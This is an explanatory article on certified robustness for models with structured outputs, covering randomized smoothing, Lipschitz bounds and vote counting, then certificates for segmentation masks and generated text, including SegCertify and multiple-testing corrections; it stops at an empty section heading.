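# Certified robustness for structured outputs such as segmentation masks and generated text

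## What a robustness certificate is and how it works for a single label

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning research that develops robustness certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output in a stated way. The first certificates were for classifiers, which return a single label for an input, such as "cat" or "stop sign" for a photograph. Other models return outputs with many components. A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, an object detector returns a set of boxes, and a language model writes text piece by piece. Researchers call these structured outputs, and each pixel label, box coordinate or piece of text is one component. Most certificates for structured outputs start from a proof about one label and then address the problems that arise when there are many.

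### Attacks, threat models and certificates

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a model give the wrong output. An attacker can shift the pixel values of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network that recognised the original will label the altered copy as something else. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack, meaning that the attacker alters the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. Researchers had shown such attacks on spam filters by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks, using the network's gradients to find the small input change that moves the output most.

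Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker can make. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes the standard one, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and may submit any input within a distance ε of the original. For images, this distance is often measured by the ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes to pixel values, or by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The choice matters because a certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel value and usually exceeds a small ℓ2 limit by a wide margin, even though people would still see the same picture.

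Most defences come without a proof. In adversarial training, the best known of these, developers generate attacks during training and teach the model the correct label for each. They then test the model by attacking it again, but a failed attack shows little about whether other attacks would succeed. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked sound against weak attacks until stronger ones broke them. A certificate covers every input in the threat model, including those produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023, *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*). For example, if the best known attack on an image succeeds at distance 0.9 and a certificate covers distances up to 0.4, the smallest attack that works lies somewhere between those distances.

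That gap can be wide, and a failure to certify does not show that an attack exists. Methods that always determine whether one exists, which Li and colleagues call complete, must solve an NP-complete problem for common networks, so their running time can grow very quickly with network size. Practical methods for large networks instead compute a bound that may be too cautious. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model is both correct and certified at a given attack size.

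### Randomized smoothing

Later work on structured outputs borrows randomized smoothing more often than any other certificate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form; two earlier papers had proved smaller guarantees for the same construction. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network, called the base model, on each copy, and takes the most common label. This majority vote defines a new classifier, the smoothed model. A small attack barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change the vote shares only slightly.

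The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel value. To certify one image, Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Turn that count into a lower confidence bound p, a number that the candidate's true share exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.001.
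4. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, which means returning no label.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The second step needs fresh copies because the copies used to pick the winning label would tend to overstate its share.

If σ = 0.25 and 95,210 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower bound p is about 0.95. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, the radius is 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41. No change to the image with ℓ2 norm below 0.41 can alter the smoothed model's label. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of norm 0.41 could move one value by about 105 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or 100 values by about 10 steps each. With only 1,000 copies and the same share of votes, p would be about 0.93 and the radius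 about 0.36.

Why does the formula hold? The proof assumes nothing about the base model except its vote share. Moving the image by some δ moves the whole noise cloud by δ, and the question is how many votes the label could lose. So one looks for the worst base model consistent with the known share p, the one that loses the most votes under this particular shift. Cohen and colleagues show that it is a linear classifier, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along the direction of δ, that boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original image, and the shift uses up ‖δ‖/σ of them. The label's share after the attack is therefore at least

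Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p). In the cat example, an attack of size 0.25 leaves the label with at least 74% of the votes. At 0.41 the guaranteed share reaches 50%, and at 0.5 it is only 36%, so a different label could win. The bound is also tight. Because the worst-case linear model really is consistent with the observed votes, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone.

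The full theorem also uses the runner-up's share, for which it needs an upper bound p_B:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The shorter formula follows from the cautious assumption that all votes not cast for the winner went to a single rival, so p_B = 1 − p.

The certificate covers only the smoothed model. The base model, used without the vote, has no certificate and is as easy to fool as before. The theorem also does not guarantee a large radius. A network trained only on clean images tends to give erratic labels under heavy noise, which leads to a small radius or an abstention. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base model on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training, which weakens the common description of smoothing as a wrapper for any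 existing model.

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, show this tradeoff. Each column below uses the noise level that worked best for its radius.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
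| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The guarantee is also probabilistic. Nobody can compute the true vote share of a large network exactly, so the procedure estimates it from a sample and has a probability of at most α of returning a false certificate. At α = 0.001, that is at most a 0.1% chance for each image. Making α smaller requires accepting a lower p or using more copies.

Certification is slow because each copy needs a forward pass, a complete run of the network. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Hardware has improved since, but the number of copies has not fallen much. Lin and colleagues still put the usual requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per input. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports 80 seconds per ImageNet image for classical smoothing and 53 seconds for its own model. Sampling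 also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p reaches only about 0.99993 at α = 0.001, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 1,000 unanimous copies the limit is about 2.5σ, so using 100 times as many copies raises it by only about half.

Everyday prediction takes less compute than certification. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues got an answer in 0.15 seconds, though the procedure abstained on 12% of images. The theorem guarantees that the winning label stays the same within the certified radius, but an attacker there can still push the vote so close to even that a small sample shows no clear winner and the procedure abstains.

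### Bounding how fast the output can change

A second source of certificates is a limit on how quickly a network's scores can move. Before choosing a label, a classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. Its Lipschitz constant L is the most those scores can change, in Euclidean length, per unit of change in the input. The margin is the lead of the top score over the next one. If an attack moves the input by ‖δ‖, the score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖, and the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2 × L‖δ‖, the worst case being one score falling while the other rises equally. The label is therefore safe for every attack of ℓ2 size below

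margin / (√2 × L).

If L = 1 and the top two scores are 3.1 and 2.4, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49. For a two-class model that chooses the label by the sign of a single score f(x), the radius is |f(x)|/L. Computing the certificate takes one forward pass. It involves no sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − α.

L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers always gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinary network that bound is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. A large margin is not enough by itself. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same image. In an ordinary network, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network built to have L = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24. Researchers therefore design every layer to have a constant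 of at most 1 and train for wide margins. This design restricts what the network can learn, and the effect is visible in ImageNet results. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, about 0.14, with a two-billion-parameter model. At radius 1 its best figure is 22.4%, well below the 37% that smoothing achieved in 2019 with a far smaller network.

The smoothing certificate also follows from a Lipschitz bound. If p(x) is the smoothed model's share of votes for a label at input x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in x, whatever the base model. Dividing the margin by this rate gives Cohen and colleagues' radius again. The noise provides the bound that an ordinary network lacks, but one can only estimate the margin by sampling.

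### Counting votes

The third argument uses voting and needs no noise. Suppose a fixed set of models votes on a label, and an attacker can control at most k of them. A controlled model does the most damage by switching its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The attacker can therefore cut the lead by at most 2k, so the label is safe if it leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. If 31 of 50 models choose "cat", 12 choose "dog" and the rest scatter, the lead is 19 and the label withstands any 9 corrupted models. With 10 corrupted, "dog" could win 22 to 21. A lead of exactly 2k can end in a tie, which the tie-breaking rule then decides.

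A voting scheme must be designed so that an attack reaches few voters. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data and leaves the test input alone. It splits the training set into disjoint parts, assigning each example by its content alone, and trains one voter per part. Adding or deleting an example then changes one part and so at most one vote; altering an example counts as a deletion plus an addition. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, it certified at least half against nine. Each voter is trained on only one part of the data, which hurts far more on CIFAR-10, the harder task. The same counting works when each voter receives a different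 part of a single input, such as one region of an image.

### What segmentation models and language models return

A segmentation model takes an image and returns a mask, an array with one class label for every pixel. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) define the model as a function from N input components to N labels. They apply the same definition to point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners produce. For a street scene of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, N is about two million. Labeling each pixel is an ordinary classification problem, with classes such as road, car and pedestrian. But modern networks use the whole image to choose each label, so a change in one corner can alter labels far away.

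The simplest measure of a mask is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label. A model that ignores small objects can still score high on it. If an image is 2% pedestrians and 98% road, a model that labels every pixel as road has a pixel accuracy of 98%. Researchers therefore also report intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900 pixels as car, 800 of them correctly, the combined area is 1,100 pixels and the IoU is 800/1,100, or 0.73. The mean IoU over classes is called mIoU. In the all-road example, the IoU is 0.98 for road and zero for pedestrians, so the mIoU is 0.49. Object detection uses the same ratio to compare a predicted box with the true one.

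A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. This is autoregressive generation: each token depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text y₁, …, y_T after a prompt x is the product of the step probabilities,

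P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Each step of text generation is a classification with the vocabulary as the set of labels, but unlike the pixels of a mask, each step depends on the tokens before it. If an attack changes the third token, every later step starts from a different sequence, and the rest of the text may be completely different. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are also about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Because prompts are discrete, threat models for text usually limit the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, whereas those for images limit a distance. Certifying a whole mask or text as if it were one label rarely works, since a single unstable component is enough to break the majority. Certifying the components one by one lets the small error probability α add up over all of them.

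## What can be guaranteed when the output has many parts

The most direct way to certify a mask or a text is to treat the entire output as one label and apply the single-label proof unchanged. Each possible mask becomes a class, and the smoothed model returns the complete mask that occurs most often across the noisy copies of the input. Fischer and colleagues call this joint classification. The proof still holds, but in practice almost no mask is predicted for a majority of the copies.

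Suppose a mask has 1,000 pixels, and under noise each keeps its usual label with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The whole mask then stays the same with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Certification requires a probability above 50%, so the method abstains, even though each pixel certified alone would have a radius of about 0.77 at σ = 0.25. For a street scene of two million pixels, the whole mask would pass 50% only if each pixel changed in fewer than about one in three million noisy copies.

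Noise tends to flip neighbouring pixels together, so a complete mask recurs more often than this arithmetic for independent pixels suggests. But correlation doesn't help if even one pixel is unsettled. If a pixel at the edge of a car is labelled car in 40% of copies, road in 35% and pavement in 25%, no complete mask can appear in more than 40% of them. Fischer and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 100 components, one of which had five times the error rate of the rest. Joint classification failed almost as soon as the error rate rose above zero. With error rates of 1% for the ordinary components and 5% for the other, the whole output is correct only 35% of the time.

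Text is harder still, because many different outputs are equally acceptable. "The museum opens at nine" and "It opens at 9 a.m." would split the vote. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, call smoothing over complete answers "essentially useless". Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, tried it on sound recordings, where Gaussian noise can be added just as it can to images. Even with their most stable models, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcriptions. In one test, voting on whole sentences left 27% of words wrong, the same as with no vote. Voting word by word lowered this to 20%, but without a certificate.

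### Why a token's certificate depends on the tokens before it

Certifying components separately makes sense for a mask because the model computes every pixel's label from the same image. In generated text, each token depends on the earlier tokens as well as the input. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that a certificate for the token at position i therefore applies only if an attacker can't change any of the tokens before it.

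In generated text, a certificate for one token applies only if the tokens before it stay the same. For example, 20 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, might vote on every token and answer a question about a museum with "The museum opens at nine." The lead for "nine" is wide enough to withstand seven corrupted models, but "opens" beat "closes" by only 12 votes to 7 and can withstand two. An attacker who corrupts three models can turn "opens" into "closes", and the reply may become "The museum closes at five." The certificate for "nine" doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the vote after "The museum opens at", which no longer takes place.

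A sound guarantee takes the smallest certified budget among the tokens. If every token in the reply can withstand two corrupted models and the attacker has only two, the first token cannot change. The second vote then follows the same words as before, so its certificate applies, and so on to the end. The first L tokens are safe against

min(k₁, k₂, …, k_L)

corrupted models, where kᵢ is the number that token i can withstand when the earlier ones stay fixed. A single weak token limits the guarantee for everything after it. This is why certificates for text usually cover a prefix, the first so many tokens. Certifying an isolated token in the middle, as one certifies an isolated pixel, would need a proof for every opening the attacker could produce.

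### Eight kinds of guarantee

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) notes that it is not obvious what robustness should mean when the output is not a single label. Researchers have proposed several definitions. In the table, x is the clean input, x′ is any input that the threat model allows, fᵢ(x) is the label of component i, and N is the number of components. Each statement must hold for every x′.

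| Guarantee | Formal statement | What a user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Every component unchanged | fᵢ(x′) = fᵢ(x) for all i | The attack made no difference |
| Certified subset | fᵢ(x′) = fᵢ(x) for all i in a stated set | Which pixels an attack cannot change |
| Minimum number unchanged | fᵢ(x′) = fᵢ(x) for at least m of the N components | How many labels survive, but not which |
| Bounded output distance | d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε₂ | How far the output can drift |
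| Bounded task performance | h(f(x′), y) ≥ b, where y is the true output and h a score | How low the score can fall |
| Stability | The first L tokens stay the same | How much of the text an attack cannot change |
| Validity | The text is not in a stated harmful set H | Which texts an attacker cannot cause |
| Bounded probability | P(text in U, given x′) ≤ ε, for an unwanted set U | How often unwanted text can appear |

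A certificate is still useful when the user's image may already have been attacked, as is often the case. If the original image lies within the radius certified for the user's image, the certified labels would have been the same without the attack.

The strictest guarantee is that every component of the output stays the same. The certified radius for a mask is then the smallest radius of any pixel, and the method must abstain on the whole image if it cannot certify even one pixel. In a synthetic test by Fischer and colleagues, certifying each component separately and requiring all of them to pass kept working at higher noise levels than joint classification, but it failed once the one bad component became too noisy. Certifying only a subset of the pixels avoids this problem by abstaining on those that cannot be certified, but it requires a correction for running many statistical tests at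 once.

A certified subset can understate what survives. It treats each component as if the attacker could prepare a separate input for it, whereas a real attacker has to change all of them with the same input. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, express the difference as the order of a sum and a minimum. Write sᵢ(x′) = 1 if component i keeps its label under x′ and 0 if it does not. Then

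Σᵢ min sᵢ(x′) ≤ min Σᵢ sᵢ(x′),

where each minimum runs over all allowed x′. The left side counts the components that no attack can change, and the right side counts those that survive the worst single attack. If an attacker can ruin either half of an image but not both, no pixel is individually safe and the left side is zero. The right side is N/2.

Multi-label classification, in which a model lists everything it finds in a photograph, falls between predicting one label and predicting a full mask. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) certifies that at least e of the true labels remain in the model's list of k labels under any attack of ℓ2 size up to R. If a photograph shows a person, a dog and a bicycle and e = 2, at least two of them stay in the list, though which two may depend on the attack. When the base model and the smoothed model each return one label, the result reduces to Cohen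 and colleagues' certificate. On the photograph collection VOC 2007, with lists of three labels and R = 0.5, *MultiGuard* certified that 66% of the true labels would remain. An earlier method that guarantees one label at a time certified 52%, and the gain came from considering the labels together in the proof.

Counting components works only if the output has a fixed list of them. Sets of detected boxes and generated pictures don't, so Kumar and Goldstein instead bound how far the output can move, using a distance the user chooses. With high probability, any input change of ℓ2 size up to ε₁ moves the output by at most ε₂. For example, if the distance is 1 − IoU and ε₂ is 0.2, the mask for the attacked input has an IoU of at least 0.8 with the clean mask.

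### Worst-case performance and the budget an attacker needs

The guarantees about unchanged labels or small distances do not refer to the correct answer. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) take the correct answer into account by asking how bad performance can get if the attacker has a budget of ε, and how large a budget the attacker needs to cause a stated amount of damage.

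The answer to the first is the worst-case performance,

h_ε(x, y) = min h(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where h is any score for which higher is better, such as pixel accuracy. The answer to the second is the generalized robustness radius. It needs a rule κ that returns 1 when the score counts as degraded, for example when pixel accuracy falls below 80%, and 0 otherwise. The radius is then

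R_κ(x, y) = the smallest ε for which some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε gives κ[h(f(x′), y)] = 1.

The radius is the infimum of the budgets that can push accuracy below a chosen threshold. For a single image and a fixed threshold, it carries the same information as worst-case accuracy. For example, if worst-case accuracy at budget 0.2 is at least 80%, the radius for pushing accuracy below 80% is at least 0.2. Computing either quantity exactly is infeasible for a real network, so a certificate gives a lower bound.

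Massena and colleagues addressed both questions on endoscopy images in which a model marks polyps. They measured the false negative rate, which is the share of true polyp pixels that the model misses. With a budget of 0.1, they certified that the model would miss no more than 61% of these pixels. At 0.3, the bound was 87%. These guarantees are valid but far too weak for a surgeon to rely on. On the other question, they certified that an attacker would need an average budget of at least 0.42 to make the model miss 70%. That figure is a mean over the test images, so a few very robust images can raise it, and it guarantees nothing about any one patient's image.

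Both definitions require the true mask y, which is available for test images but not for a new patient's image. For use after deployment, Massena and colleagues replace y with the model's output on the unperturbed image, so the guarantee becomes a bound on the share of pixels that keep their predicted label.

### Stability, validity and probability for text

Stability and validity are Ghitu and Wicker's terms. Their attacker changes training examples but not the prompt, so x′ in the table becomes an altered training set. A reply is stable up to length L against k changes if its first L tokens stay the same for every training set that differs from the clean one by at most k examples. It is valid against k changes if no such training set can make the model produce a text from the harmful set.

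With one label out of ten, preventing any change is similar to preventing a particular change. For text, the two tasks are very different because most changes to the wording are harmless. Suppose the harmful set for the museum's assistant contains the wrong opening times. If an attack changes "The museum opens at nine" to "It opens at nine", stability fails at the first token but validity still holds. The proofs also differ. An attacker can break stability by changing any one token, but must succeed at every token to produce one exact harmful sentence, so blocking a single step is enough to prevent that sentence.

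Models that sample their tokens at random need a probabilistic guarantee, since almost every text has some small chance of appearing. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability of harmful output for one fixed prompt, and *BEAVER* (2025) also works prompt by prompt. Such bounds help developers test a model before release, but they do not cover an attacker, who can change that probability by adding a word to the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, instead seek bounds that hold for every possible prompt.

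Their certificate limits the probability of each unwanted text separately:

P(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every text y in U.

A limit on the probability of each text in U is weaker than a limit on the probability of getting any text in U. Adding up the individual limits gives a valid bound on the total, but U is exponentially large, so the bound can be useless. If each text has a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and there are 10¹⁵ of them, the sum is 100,000, while a probability is never more than 1. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that answers ten requests per second and can tolerate one unwanted reply a year, for which they suggest ε of about 10⁻⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this ε guarantees the target only if it limits the total probability of the unwanted set, rather than the probability of each text.

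### Which guarantees imply which

If no component changes, the output distance is zero and the score is the same as it was without an attack. If a specific set of m pixels is certified, then at least m pixels stay unchanged under any single attack. But a guarantee that at least m pixels stay unchanged does not certify a specific set of m, as the half-image example shows. That weaker guarantee is also a distance bound. If d is the fraction of the N pixels that differ, then d is at most ε₂ = 1 − m/N.

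Turning a limit on how many pixels an attack can change into a guarantee about task performance requires knowing how accurate the clean output was. Suppose a mask has 10,000 pixels, of which 9,500 are right, and no attack can change more than 300. At least 9,200 then stay right, so worst-case pixel accuracy is at least 92%. But an attack within that limit could still erase a pedestrian who covers 100 pixels, reducing the IoU for that class to zero. Ruling this out requires a bound on the pedestrian's pixels specifically, like the one Massena and colleagues use for polyps.

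A distance bound also gives a performance bound if the distance obeys the triangle inequality, as 1 − IoU does. If the clean mask has an IoU of 0.9 with the truth and the distance bound ε₂ is 0.2, the attacked mask is at most 0.1 + 0.2 away from the truth, so its IoU is at least 0.7. Stable performance again does not imply a stable mask, because pixel accuracy can stay at 92% while an attacker moves the errors from the sky to the road.

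For text, stability of the whole reply implies validity only if the original reply was outside the harmful set. If the original was harmful, stability guarantees that it stays harmful. Validity rules out only the texts in the set, so a harmful paraphrase that nobody included is still possible.

Several guarantees are easiest to meet with a useless model. A model that labels every pixel as road never changes its output, so if it has 98% pixel accuracy on a nearly empty street, it keeps that accuracy under any attack. A method that abstains everywhere never issues a false certificate, and Fischer and colleagues note that their guarantee would permit an empty certified set. Ghitu and Wicker saw a milder form of this problem in language models. Certified robustness rose in the later parts of replies, but when they read the replies, they found that many had turned into boilerplate or refusals.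 Splitting the training data among more models made the effect stronger because each model had less data to learn from.

Emde and colleagues evaluate a reply by how likely it is under a small model trained only on the permitted subject. That model is not given the prompt, which is why the bound holds for every prompt. But a certified model can still give a bad answer. They give the example of a tax assistant, which must be able to answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, and so can give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower.

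## Certifying each pixel by adding random noise

SegCertify, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2021, certifies a subset of an image's pixels and abstains on the others. It was the first method to certify masks of real street scenes at competitive accuracy, and researchers still use it. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to certify masks of faces.

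Fischer and colleagues designed the algorithm to handle two problems. One unstable pixel can prevent certification of the whole mask, and small error probabilities add up over millions of tests. If every pixel had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels would contain about 2,100 false certificates on average, and nobody could tell which they were.

### The algorithm

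SegCertify handles unstable pixels by labeling a pixel only if one label's share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ. The user sets τ to at least one half before seeing any votes.

1. Run the base model on n₀ noisy copies and take each pixel's most frequent label as its candidate. Niazi and colleagues use 30 copies for this.
2. Run the base model on n fresh noisy copies and count how often each pixel's candidate comes up.
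3. For each pixel, compute a p-value, which here is the probability of a count at least this high if the candidate's true share were only τ.
4. Compare the p-values with a cutoff that allows for the number of pixels. Pixels that pass keep their candidate label, and the method abstains on the rest.
5. Return the mask with a single radius for all labelled pixels, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ).

Each forward pass produces a vote for every pixel, so the same n noisy copies can be used for the whole image. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is about 0.17 at τ = 0.75 and about 0.41 at τ = 0.95. The radius depends only on σ and τ, so it understates the robustness of very stable pixels. A pixel that keeps its label in 99.9% of noisy copies could have a radius of 0.77 if certified individually, but SegCertify certifies it only to 0.17 at τ = 0.75.

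The theorem concerns the set I of pixels whose winning label has a true share above τ. For every change δ to the image with

‖δ‖ < σ × Φ⁻¹(τ),

all pixels in I keep their winning label. The proof applies Cohen and colleagues' bound to each pixel as a separate classifier. A label whose share exceeds τ keeps more than half of the votes under any such δ. The bound for one pixel makes no assumption about the others, so it holds for all of them under the same δ. Chance enters only because nobody knows exactly which pixels belong to I. The statistical test has to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − α, every pixel it passes really is in I.

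Fischer and colleagues state the theorem as if the thresholded model gave the same output on the original and attacked images, which is slightly more than the bound supports. Suppose a label has 80% of the votes, σ is 0.25 and τ is 0.75. After an attack of size 0.15, the bound guarantees the label about 60% of the votes. That is still a majority, but it is below τ, so SegCertify might abstain on that pixel if run on the attacked image. An attacker within the radius can therefore make SegCertify abstain on a certified pixel, but can't make it output a different label.

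### Correcting for millions of tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false result among many tests. SegCertify keeps this rate at or below α for the whole image, so with α = 0.001 there is at most a 0.1% chance that the mask contains any false certificate.

The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which passes a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of pixels. Each unstable pixel then has at most an α/N chance of passing by luck. There are at most N such pixels, so the chance that any of them passes is at most α.

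Holm's method starts with the same cutoff as Bonferroni, α/N, but raises it as pixels pass. Once r pixels have passed, it compares the remaining p-values with α/(N − r), and it continues until no more pass. It never certifies fewer pixels than Bonferroni. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a short proof that raising the cutoff is safe. Suppose M pixels are unstable. With probability at least 1 − α, all of their p-values are above α/M. In that case, Holm's method never passes an unstable pixel, because before its first mistake it could have passed only the N − M stable pixels, so its cutoff could not have risen above α/M.

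Neither proof requires the tests to be independent, which matters because all pixels share the same noisy copies and neighbouring pixels tend to flip together. Hemerik notes that both methods are overly cautious when tests are strongly and positively related, so the true error rate for a mask is probably well below α. Taking advantage of this relationship would require a different test.

A weaker guarantee permits a few errors. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) defines the k-FWER as the probability of k or more false results, and shows that a cutoff of kα/N keeps it at or below α. The expected number of false certificates is then at most kα, so the chance of getting k or more is at most α. This proof doesn't require independence either.

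The table compares the cutoffs for an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels with n = 100, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. The number of votes follows from the binomial distribution.

| Correction | Cutoff for the p-value | Votes needed out of 100 | What holds with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻³ | 89 | A given unstable pixel does not pass |
| Bonferroni | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 98 | No false certificates |
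| Holm | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, rising as pixels pass | 98, then 97 once 77% of pixels have passed | No false certificates |
| k-FWER, k = 1% of pixels | 10⁻⁵ | 93 | Fewer than about 21,000 false certificates |

On a large image, Holm's method lowers the number of votes a pixel needs by only one or two compared with Bonferroni. Allowing errors lowers it further but makes the guarantee much less useful, because all 21,000 errors could fall on one pedestrian. Hemerik points out that a procedure allowed k errors can always pass k − 1 tests at random, whatever the data, and still satisfy the definition. If a mask has only 30,000 certified pixels and 21,000 errors are allowed, most of the certifications could be false.

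Fischer and colleagues compared the corrections in a synthetic test with 100 components and one bad one. Binomial arithmetic shows how SegCertify behaves in such a case at n = 100 and τ = 0.75. With 100 tests, Bonferroni requires 93 of the 100 votes to match. If the error rate is 1% for the ordinary components and 5% for the bad one, the ordinary components pass almost every time and the bad one passes 87% of the time. If the rates rise to 5% and 25%, the bad component no longer exceeds the threshold, so SegCertify should abstain on it. Bonferroni still certifies about 87% of the others, and Holm's method certifies about 98%.

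Fischer and colleagues also varied the number of components from 100 to a million and allowed error budgets of one, two or four components, or of 0.1% or 1% of all components. A component with a 5% error rate passes Bonferroni 87% of the time in an output of 100 components but only 12% of the time in an output of a million. A fixed budget of four errors makes little difference in an output of a million, because the cutoff still shrinks as components are added. The cutoff stays constant only if the budget grows in proportion to the output. Alternatively, increasing the number of copies to 500 would let the same component pass nearly every time, even among a million.

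### How many noisy copies an image needs

Even a pixel that gets the same label in every copy needs enough copies to pass. Its p-value is τⁿ, the probability that a label with a true share of τ would win n times in a row. Under Bonferroni this must be at most α/N, so

n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

With α = 0.001, the minimum number of copies is:

| Threshold τ | One test | Image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels |
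|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.95 | 135 | 419 |

Going from one test to two million only triples the minimum number of copies, because the minimum grows with the logarithm of N. These minimums explain why Fischer and colleagues paired n = 100 with τ = 0.75 and n = 500 with τ = 0.95. Both choices leave little slack at full resolution. At τ = 0.95, Bonferroni requires 499 matching votes out of 500, so a pixel fails if just two copies vote differently from the rest.

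Single-label smoothing often uses 100,000 noisy copies because it needs a precise estimate of the vote share to prove the largest radius it can. SegCertify only has to show that the share exceeds a fixed threshold τ. Its radius is therefore smaller, at most 1.64σ with τ = 0.95, compared with about 3.8σ for a single label when all 100,000 copies agree.

Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. For a radius of 0.17, they certified 85% of pixels as correct with 120 copies at σ = 0.2, but at most 39% with 60 copies, at σ = 0.4. A radius of 0.17 at σ = 0.2 requires a τ of about 0.80, and at that threshold a pixel needs at least 95 copies to be certified, even if every copy gives it the same label. No pixel could have passed with 60 copies at σ = 0.2, so they had to use stronger noise, which damaged the image more.

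Massena and colleagues found that SegCertify took about a minute per image, far too slow for a moving car, while their Lipschitz networks are hundreds of times faster. Most of that minute does not seem to be spent running the network, since doubling the number of noisy copies from 60 to 120 added only three seconds. They attribute part of the time to computing a p-value for each pixel. But the p-value depends only on the vote count, and 120 copies allow just 121 possible counts, so a program could compute each value once and look it up, though the forward passes would still take as long as before.

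### Accuracy on street scenes and photographs

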